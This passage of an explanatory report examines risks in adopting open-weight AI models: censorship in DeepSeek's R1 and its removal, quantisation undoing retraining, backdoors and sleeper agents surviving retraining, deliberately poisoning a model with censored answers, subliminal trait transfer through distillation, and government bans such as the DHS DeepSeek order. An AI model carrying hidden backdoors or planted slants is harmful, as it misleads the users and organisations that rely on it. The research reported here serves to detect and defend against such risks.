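The format does not protect against code that comes with the weights. Some tools package a model in a container with the software needed to run it, and Verma and Patel describe how a start-up script in the container could steal passwords. Attackers can also target the libraries that a model needs. In 2022 somebody planted a counterfeit copy of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and it collected data from the machines that installed it. Buyers can limit these attacks by opening unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

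Malicious files also have little to do with a developer's nationality. Anyone with an account can upload a tampered copy of an American model.

### Retraining DeepSeek's R1

Running the model yourself removes any restriction the developer applies through filters on its own service. But Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the weights remains in every copy and every retrained version.

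DeepSeek's R1 has restrictions of this kind. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused to answer only 2.7% of them and gave a stock statement favourable to China in response to the rest, usually without reasoning first. The team then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of those subjects.

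In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove this censorship. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them, used it to pick out 40,000 sensitive prompts, and trained R1 on those prompts paired with new answers. Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Users of R1 1776 therefore have to trust Perplexity's choices on those subjects instead of DeepSeek's.

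Perplexity reports on R1 1776's Hugging Face page that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples and found its mathematics and reasoning as good as the original R1's. Naseh and colleagues independently checked the model by sending all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's service. They found no refusals or stock answers, but the answers were not always reliable. When GPT-4.1 compared them with answers the team had coaxed out of the original R1, it judged R1 1776 more accurate only 42% of the time.

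Rager and colleagues got a different result when they tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it refused none of the political subjects they checked, but a compressed copy refused ten groups of them, including Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was running the compressed copy in its own service. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025, which may explain why Naseh's team, whose paper appeared in May, found nothing.

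The compression was quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale so that the model needs less memory. Rounding can undo retraining if the retraining moved many weights only slightly. Suppose a weight was 0.512 in R1 and 0.514 after Perplexity's training. Both round to 0.51 at two decimal places, so the change is lost. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this is what happened, but their result shows that a buyer needs to test the exact version it will run. This matters especially for self-hosting, because buyers often compress large models to fit the hardware they can afford.

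*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes other projects that removed R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights most associated with it. Their developers report that the models answer political questions and still do well on standard tests.

A restriction may be easier to remove if the developer added it late in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later one's internal activations on harmless text. The two then matched on most subjects but differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. This is consistent with Alibaba having added the sensitivity in post-training, though it does not show intent. A buyer might avoid the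 restriction by starting from the earlier version, where the developer publishes one, but that version would still carry any slant from state media in its pretraining text.

### What retraining leaves in place

Perplexity could remove R1's restrictions because it knew which subjects to cover. Even a developer's post-training, done without that kind of knowledge, did not remove the backdoors in Hu's agents or in the sleeper agents. An adopter usually trains on less data than a developer, and on a narrower range of subjects, so its training would probably remove less.

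The usual method of retraining also leaves the original weights untouched. Most adopters can't afford to adjust every weight, so they use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each block of original weights W₀ and adds a small correction, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers that training adjusts, r is their width (the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. W₀ still contains everything the first developer put into it. The adapter can outweigh it, but is trained to do so only on text like the new examples.

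Some adopters do far more training of their own. Cursor's Lee Robinson claimed that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Training on that scale could damage a backdoor, though only by accident.

#### Passing censorship on through distillation

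A company can also reuse a model by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way by training models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on all six and found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of the answers.

Yet Rager and colleagues found that the largest of the six refused requests about Chinese politics. The two teams used different questions. About 90% of Naseh's came from Reddit and Twitter posts, while Rager's team had the model write its own. It isn't clear whether this explains the disagreement, so it remains uncertain how much censorship these models inherited.

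Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily someone could deliberately pass censorship on to another model. They took 1,000 examples used to teach reasoning, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the mixture. With 30 censored answers added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor its answers on other subjects related to China. Its scores in mathematics and science stayed close to those of a model trained without the additions, so a company that checked only those skills would have missed the change. The 30 answers made up about 3% of the training set, and the experiment does not show whether 30 would be enough in a set the size of DeepSeek's.

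### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company that distils a model can search the outputs for censored answers and remove them. Some traits may pass to the new model anyway. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
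2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Their explanation is that a shared starting point makes imitation spill over. Let θ₀ be the weights both models start with, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Under certain conditions, a small training step s that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's cannot point away from Δ:

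s · Δ ≥ 0.

Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls. If the student has different starting weights, the same training does not tend to pass on that preference.

Later work suggests that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models under varying conditions. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the comparison students, which were trained on neutral numbers. This happened in 97% of runs when the pair were identical Pythia models with 160 million weights, and the typical rise in probability in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the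 order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

#### How fragile is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. They found that it disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of using an adapter, and that it depended on the surrounding text. In one test, a Qwen model trained to like wolves named them in 50% of answers when its prompt opened with the same standard sentence as in training, but in only 13% without that sentence, close to the original model's 9%.

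Feng and colleagues agree that full retraining usually passes on little of a teacher model's hidden trait, but they dispute that the effect is specific to LoRA. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully retrained student named the cat in 3% of answers, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA adapter. Other methods that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did adding more number lists. Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full retraining in their small models. LoRA, the cheapest and most common way to retrain a model, may therefore also be the most likely to pass on hidden traits.

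Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and they don't show that a backdoor with a trigger would pass from model to model in the same way. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, perhaps for a country or a religion, answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every reference to that preference. The preference can still pass between different model families, but Feng and colleagues cite evidence that the filtered answers contain faint traces of it that a careful reader can find.

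A company can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher and a student built on different base models. To do this, it needs to know which base model each one uses, and a few families account for a large share of the models available.

### Products built on Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family, according to a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission report cited by the newsletter Silicon Sands News. The newsletter also cites a Stanford estimate that Chinese models made up 63% of new derivatives in 2025. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to mid-2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. These figures measure interest better than use, because a student's experiment and a bank's installation each count as a download.

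Hugging Face lists 11 models that other people made by retraining R1 1776, and 12 compressed versions of it. Rager's finding suggests that some of the compressed versions might have regained restrictions that Perplexity removed, but nobody appears to have checked them all.

Several American companies have built products on Chinese models. The legal AI firm Harvey based its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing American demand, but it cites Harvey's own account. Cognition, which makes coding agents, said only that its SWE-1.5 was built on a leading open-source model. When users asked the tool what it was built on, it seemed to refer to GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company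 Zhipu. Zhipu then suggested that the base was its GLM 4.6, and Cognition did not comment, according to Maruccia in *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*. Cursor did not name the base of its first Composer model either, but users noticed that the model occasionally wrote in Chinese.

Such clues are weak evidence. A model can misstate its own origin because its training text includes other chatbots' answers, and many models from outside China can write Chinese. An identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5", which an outside developer intercepted in Composer 2's traffic, was much stronger evidence, but the developer was lucky to find it. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

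A buyer has few other ways to find out which model a product is built on. Hugging Face shows which models a model was built from if the uploader declares them, but a company that sells access to a closed product need not publish anything there. Suppliers may also have commercial reasons not to disclose the base model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), having its own model is strategically important for Cursor because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models. Customers may value its product less if they see it as a retrained Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

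Customers who learn which base model a product uses may still find the supplier slow to replace it. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models in American companies. Cursor, which SpaceX had bought in August, told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" open-weight models from China because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A company that changes its base model must repeat the retraining, because an adapter made for one model's weights does not fit another's. It must also rewrite its prompts and redo its tests. Self-hosting protects a company from a sudden shut-off, but the company will still have to do this work if it later wants a newer model and the original developer has stopped publishing them.

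## Which governments have excluded models because of where they were built?

Suppliers to the US government have less freedom than Cursor to decide when to drop a Chinese model. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. Australia, Taiwan, Italy and the Czech Republic had restricted DeepSeek earlier, under quite different laws. Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's app and online service, but the order has no exception for weights that an agency runs itself, and it also covers some other companies' products.

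### Two ways to exclude a supplier

DHS acted under FASCSA, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive that barred federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. FASCSA gives the government two procedures for excluding a supplier.

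One procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from several agencies. The Council investigates a supplier and can recommend excluding it from future purchases, removing its products from existing systems, or both. The supplier has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) for intelligence agencies. Each can adopt, change or decline the recommendation. The government publishes the resulting orders but not the Council's recommendations. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice of an order.

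The other procedure lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the Council. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the agency head must find in writing that it is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency head can delay the notice in an urgent case.

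The government issued its first order through the Council in September 2025, when the DNI excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. LexBlog noted that the order gave no reason. FASCSA therefore does not require an excluded supplier to come from a hostile country, and the public may never see the evidence against the supplier.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, applies these orders to contracts through clause 52.204-30, which agencies have had to include in all new contracts since 4 December 2023. A contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months (Mayer Brown, 2026). If an order might affect its supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers, and report what it finds within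 three business days. The clause defines this inquiry as a search of information the company already has and does not require an audit. The contractor must also put the same clause in all its subcontracts.

The US government is rewriting the FAR, so newer contracts may contain the same duties under clause 52.240-91. A DHS guide to the rewrite places the rules on FASCSA orders at 40.204-1.

### What the DeepSeek order requires

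According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the DeepSeek order is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, and the signed text is in the government's docket DHS-2026-0628. Reports differ on when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it. CyberScoop gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* gives 26 July. The best-supported date is 24 July, which appears in IBTimes UK, in an analysis by the law firm Wiley, and in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, which quotes the signed order. If 24 July is correct, the order had been in force for 88 days when the Federal Register published it.

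The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove these products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Wiley quotes both requirements in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

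Wiley's quotation mentions third-party products only in the instruction about removal. According to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report published by KSL, agencies may not buy these products either. The difference probably matters little in practice, because an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it immediately.

The order does not cover purchases by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems and the systems they use for the most tightly held intelligence. However, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department have issued separate FASCSA orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring reports that neither of those orders includes reasons and that the civilian order is broader, because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations.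 Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

An agency can ask for an exemption, a waiver of particular steps or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the agency must name the product and the provision, explain why an exception is justified (for example, because removal would disrupt a critical function), and describe how it will reduce the risk in the meantime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or denies each request in writing.

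ExecutiveGov reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order, while CyberScoop reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. If the first account is right, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication. A company that sold an agency a DeepSeek-based tool could have urged its customer to apply by then only if it had learned of the order some other way.

Until agencies finish removing the products, DHS encourages them to monitor their network traffic, keep better logs and watch for data leaving their systems. The secretary must review the order every year.

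### DHS's reasons and the evidence for them

According to Mullin's letter, DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes the letter most fully, and MeriTalk also reports a concern about biased or harmful content. The table separates the reasons that apply only to DeepSeek's own service and app from those that would apply to an agency running the weights itself.

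| Reason | What it concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide powers to reach company systems | Hosted service | DeepSeek acknowledges the location, and Chinese law allows demands for data; DHS cites no actual demand |
| DeepSeek collects personal information from account holders and may track their devices | Hosted service and app | DeepSeek's privacy policy describes the collection; DHS presents the tracking only as a possibility |
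| Officials' prompts may send sensitive data to China | Hosted service and app | Follows from the way any hosted chatbot works |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | App | Published security research |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights | DHS cites the research on the iPhone app |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Weights | Independent tests have found political restrictions and slant |

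The evidence about DeepSeek's hosted service is good. The company says in its own policy that it sends users' requests and uploaded files to servers in China, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. That gives DHS a reason to keep government data off those servers, even without proof that Chinese intelligence has read anyone's prompts. Some early claims went further. In 2025 Ivan Tsarynny, head of the Canadian security company Feroot, told ABC News that DeepSeek's code contained direct links to servers and companies under the Chinese government's control. Such links show where data could go, but not that the government has used them.

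The malware claim is much weaker. IBTimes UK reports that DHS supported it with research on the iPhone app, but the app sends prompts to a server and doesn't contain the model. Flaws in the app therefore don't show what is in the weights. DeepSeek also publishes its weights in safetensors, a format that doesn't hold executable code, so a backdoor trained into the model is a more plausible worry than malware.

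In August 2025, U.S. senators asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models (*Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model*, 2025). The department's testing body, CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek the next month and reported no planted backdoor.

CAISI found that DeepSeek agents were far more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions. That finding would have been a better argument against the weights than flaws in an iPhone app, as would CrowdStrike's work on insecure code, even though the cause of the insecure code is unknown. Neither appears in the published accounts of the order. The accounts do show that DHS understood the difference between the service and the model, because the passage about collecting personal information covers only "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models".

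An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own disconnected servers would avoid the first four risks in the table, yet the order gives it no automatic exemption. DHS could reasonably reply that no available test can rule out a backdoor, and that checking a supplier's name is simpler than checking how every office has installed a model. The government also has other models to choose from. But DHS's reasoning would also justify excluding any open-weight model whose maker the government distrusts, and the order names only DeepSeek. CyberScoop points out that officials have similar worries about Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, yet a civilian agency could replace a DeepSeek model with either of them without breaching this order.

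### What counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations"?

Suppose a company sells a civilian agency a tool that summarises public comments on proposed regulations. The company could have used DeepSeek in several ways:

1. The tool sends each comment to DeepSeek's own service. Data reaches China, and the order plainly applies.
2. The tool runs DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud. No data reaches DeepSeek, but the tool depends on a DeepSeek model and almost certainly falls under the order.
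3. The tool runs R1 1776, the version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship. An American company now supplies the model, but most of what is in the weights came from DeepSeek. The order probably applies.
4. The company trained an American model on answers it had collected from R1. The tool contains no DeepSeek weights, although some of R1's behaviour may have passed into it. The words "developed using" seem to fit, but an official could also decide that the finished tool has no DeepSeek implementation in it.
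5. The tool runs an American model, and one of the company's programmers used DeepSeek to help write the code for its menus. ITPro's summary, that the ban covers any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, would include this tool.
6. The company trained its own model with DeepSeek's published software. Programmers often call a working version of a method an "implementation", so the phrase could even cover this. DeepSeek has released libraries for fast arithmetic and for communication between chips, and they contain no model at all.

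The risks DHS describes become less relevant further down this list. In the fifth case, DeepSeek may have seen some of the company's code but has no access to the agency's data. In the sixth, anyone can check the source code for hidden functions, which isn't possible with weights. An interpretation that stopped at the third case would cover every product that contains DeepSeek's weights. One that included the fourth would also cover traits passed on through distillation, but would be much harder to enforce because the finished model may contain no recognisable sign of its teacher model.

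Contractors would have trouble with the wider readings. Wiley advises that the inquiry must cover DeepSeek-based products used in performing a contract as well as those delivered to the government, including subcontractors' products. But a contractor only has to search the information it already has. If a subcontractor never disclosed its base model, the contractor could inquire honestly and report nothing even though its product breached the order. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the wording raises "significant questions" about where software comes from, and that the requirements need to be clear and technically enforceable.

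### China's reply and other objections

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of using national security as a cover for suppressing Chinese companies. It urged Washington to revoke the order and cited China's cybersecurity and personal information laws as protection for users, in a statement quoted at length in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems*. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm China's interests but announced none. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report KSAT published as *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

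The ministry's statement does not answer DHS's main point, which is that Chinese law lets the state obtain data from companies. China's foreign ministry came closer to answering it in February 2025, when Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek. The Nation's *China slams 'overstretching' national security amid ban on DeepSeek in S.Korea, Australia* reported that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had never asked and would never ask any company or individual "to collect or store data against laws". That assurance does not cover the demands DHS is worried about, which are those that Chinese law allows.

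Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, argued in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the order would substantially raise the cost of AI for American agencies and contractors, and would do little to slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Global Times is a state newspaper, but his second point is hard to dispute, because the order was never meant to bind private users. The effect on costs depends on how many agency systems were using DeepSeek, and several large agencies had blocked it long before the order.

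CyberScoop noted that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and data collection would apply equally to American models. Chinese and American models differ in which government can demand users' prompts, so the order is partly a judgment about China rather than about DeepSeek's conduct.

### Earlier American limits

American restrictions on DeepSeek began within days of R1's launch in January 2025. The Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in any capacity, NASA announced a ban, and the Pentagon's network agency blocked access after reports that staff had used the chatbot on work devices. Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia followed within weeks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). BGR has since counted at least 17 states with some kind of government ban.

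These early bans mostly covered apps and websites. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes an email that told Commerce Department staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". Not every block depended on country of origin. FedScoop reported that one agency had blocked DeepSeek along with other public AI sites, based on risk ratings from Microsoft.

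Congress has also acted on defence and intelligence systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bans DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, at the Pentagon, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source on law, though the ban would help explain why DHS left the Pentagon out of its order. A legislative provision catalogued in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the DNI to write standards for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. The standards must include exceptions for national security and research, so an intelligence agency could still study the model.

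Two bills introduced in 2025 would add to these limits. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act covers one company. The No Adversarial AI Act would create a register of AI systems from "foreign adversary" countries and a procedure for removing systems from it. This second bill would come much closer to a general ban by origin than the DHS order, which required an investigation of one named supplier. Inside Global Tech warned in 2025 that regulators could apply a statutory ban to all federal contractors, perhaps without exempting ordinary commercial products or very small purchases.

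#### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, under Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal 2021. The law requires an updated list every year until the end of 2030, according to a Department of Defense (2026) notice published on 10 June. The Pentagon can list a company for its ties to China's military, security or industrial policy bodies without finding anything wrong with its products.

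Listing under Section 1260H has a different effect from a FASCSA order. DLA Piper (2026) describes the section as mainly a disclosure requirement that may lead other agencies to act. It does not make civilian agencies remove anything. From 30 June 2026, a separate law bars the Pentagon from signing new contracts with listed companies. A year later, the law also bars it from buying their products through other suppliers.

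The list covers AI companies as well as makers of chips, ships and drones, and it can change unpredictably. Kharon reported that the Pentagon once published a version that included Alibaba, then withdrew it from the Federal Register without explanation. A company choosing a base model for a defence product therefore has to consider which developers might be listed later, as well as those listed now.

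### How other countries restricted DeepSeek

National bans differ in whom they bind and what they forbid, though news reports often list them together. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, for example, names Italy among the countries that blocked DeepSeek's app on government devices, but Italy's best-known measure came from its data protection authority and concerned ordinary users.

| Country | Who acted, and under what powers | Who is bound | Self-hosted weights |
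|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, February 2025 | Head of the Home Affairs department, under the government's protective security policy | Federal government bodies | Not clearly exempt |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Digital ministry, under rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Public agencies, public schools, state-owned firms and critical infrastructure | Not clearly exempt |
| Italy, January 2025 | Data protection authority, under EU privacy law | DeepSeek itself | Not affected |
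| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Cabinet decision and a warning from the cybersecurity agency | State administration; other regulated bodies must consider the warning | Exempt from the warning if they have no contact with DeepSeek's servers |
| United States, July 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary, under FASCSA | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Covered |

Australia directed federal bodies to prevent access to DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and to remove any they found. Because the government was instructing its own bodies, it needed no new law, and the direction doesn't bind private companies. Taiwan's restriction covers more of the economy because it includes critical infrastructure.

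Italy's data protection authority barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority could have done the same to an American company that gave that answer, and in 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds. Italy's order is therefore not really an exclusion by origin. It also does not affect an Italian company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, because DeepSeek itself then processes no data.

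The Czech measures fit the evidence most closely. The cybersecurity agency based its warning on DeepSeek's data collection and exposure to Chinese law, and exempted open models that users run locally without contacting DeepSeek. Users of those models are left to deal with any backdoor or slant in the weights. The American order avoids that problem but also forbids uses in which DeepSeek receives no data.

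South Korea blocked DeepSeek ministry by ministry. The foreign, trade and defence ministries did so in February 2025, and the environment ministry followed the next day. According to The Nation, the environment ministry left other AI services such as ChatGPT available, so officials could still send prompts abroad, but to the United States rather than China.

### Limits on American technology

China restricts foreign AI more broadly than any of these countries restricts DeepSeek. Its 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese law, including its rules on political content. ChatGPT is blocked in mainland China, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. In 2023 China's internet regulator also told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying chips from the American company Micron. It cited serious security risks but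 did not describe them in detail, and, as with Acronis, the public did not see the evidence.

China also favours domestic products in ordinary government purchasing. Since January 2026, officials have deducted 20% from the price of qualifying Chinese-made goods when comparing bids. If a qualifying domestic server costs 110,000 yuan and a foreign one costs 100,000, they treat the domestic bid as 88,000 and it wins on price. The rule mainly concerns physical goods, so it affects the machines that run AI more than the models.

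European governments have mostly used preferences instead of bans. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services for sensitive data under the SecNumCloud scheme. To qualify, a provider must be protected from non-European laws such as the US CLOUD Act. A single shareholder based outside the EU may own at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together may own at most 39%. France's armed forces ministry has also signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, whose models it plans to run on infrastructure under French control. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 gave governments outside the United States another reason to want such arrangements, because they had done nothing to prompt the order that caused it.

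The French certification depends on who controls the provider, not who wrote its software. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence firm Thales, qualified in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. The DHS order would still exclude an American company that hosted DeepSeek's weights in the same way.

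## Can a domestic developer's own restrictions make it a supply-chain risk?

In March 2026, four months before Homeland Security signed the DeepSeek order, the Pentagon used the same statute, FASCSA, to exclude the Claude models of Anthropic, an American developer. It did so because Anthropic would not let the military use them for two purposes. Anthropic had stated these limits openly, and the Pentagon never claimed to have found hidden behaviour in Claude. Anthropic challenged two supply-chain-risk designations in separate courts. A federal judge in California struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The designations were made under laws that define supply-chain risk differently, but the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted.

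### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government did not dispute most of the facts in it, though many come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models for national security customers, through partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks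 without a person approving the strike.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, over the next three months. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to be used in them safely. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

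The Pentagon maintained that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. Michael later testified that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either of the company's limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

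The two sides also disagreed about a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a defence software company. Michael said the executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), drawing on press reports that Anthropic put in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The record before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

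### The ultimatum and the designations

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

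One of Hegseth's two threats would have removed Claude from military systems, and the other would have forced its developer to keep supplying it. Lin took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The conflict between the threats is not conclusive evidence, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when its product is essential. But her inference is reasonable, because forcing a company to keep supplying a model would be an odd choice if the Pentagon feared the company might secretly tamper with it.

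At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for unrelated work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this restriction on contractors.

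On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two laws. One was section 3252, a defence statute that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The other was FASCSA. Hegseth used its single-agency procedure and declared the matter urgent. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no American company had previously been publicly designated under these laws.

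Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

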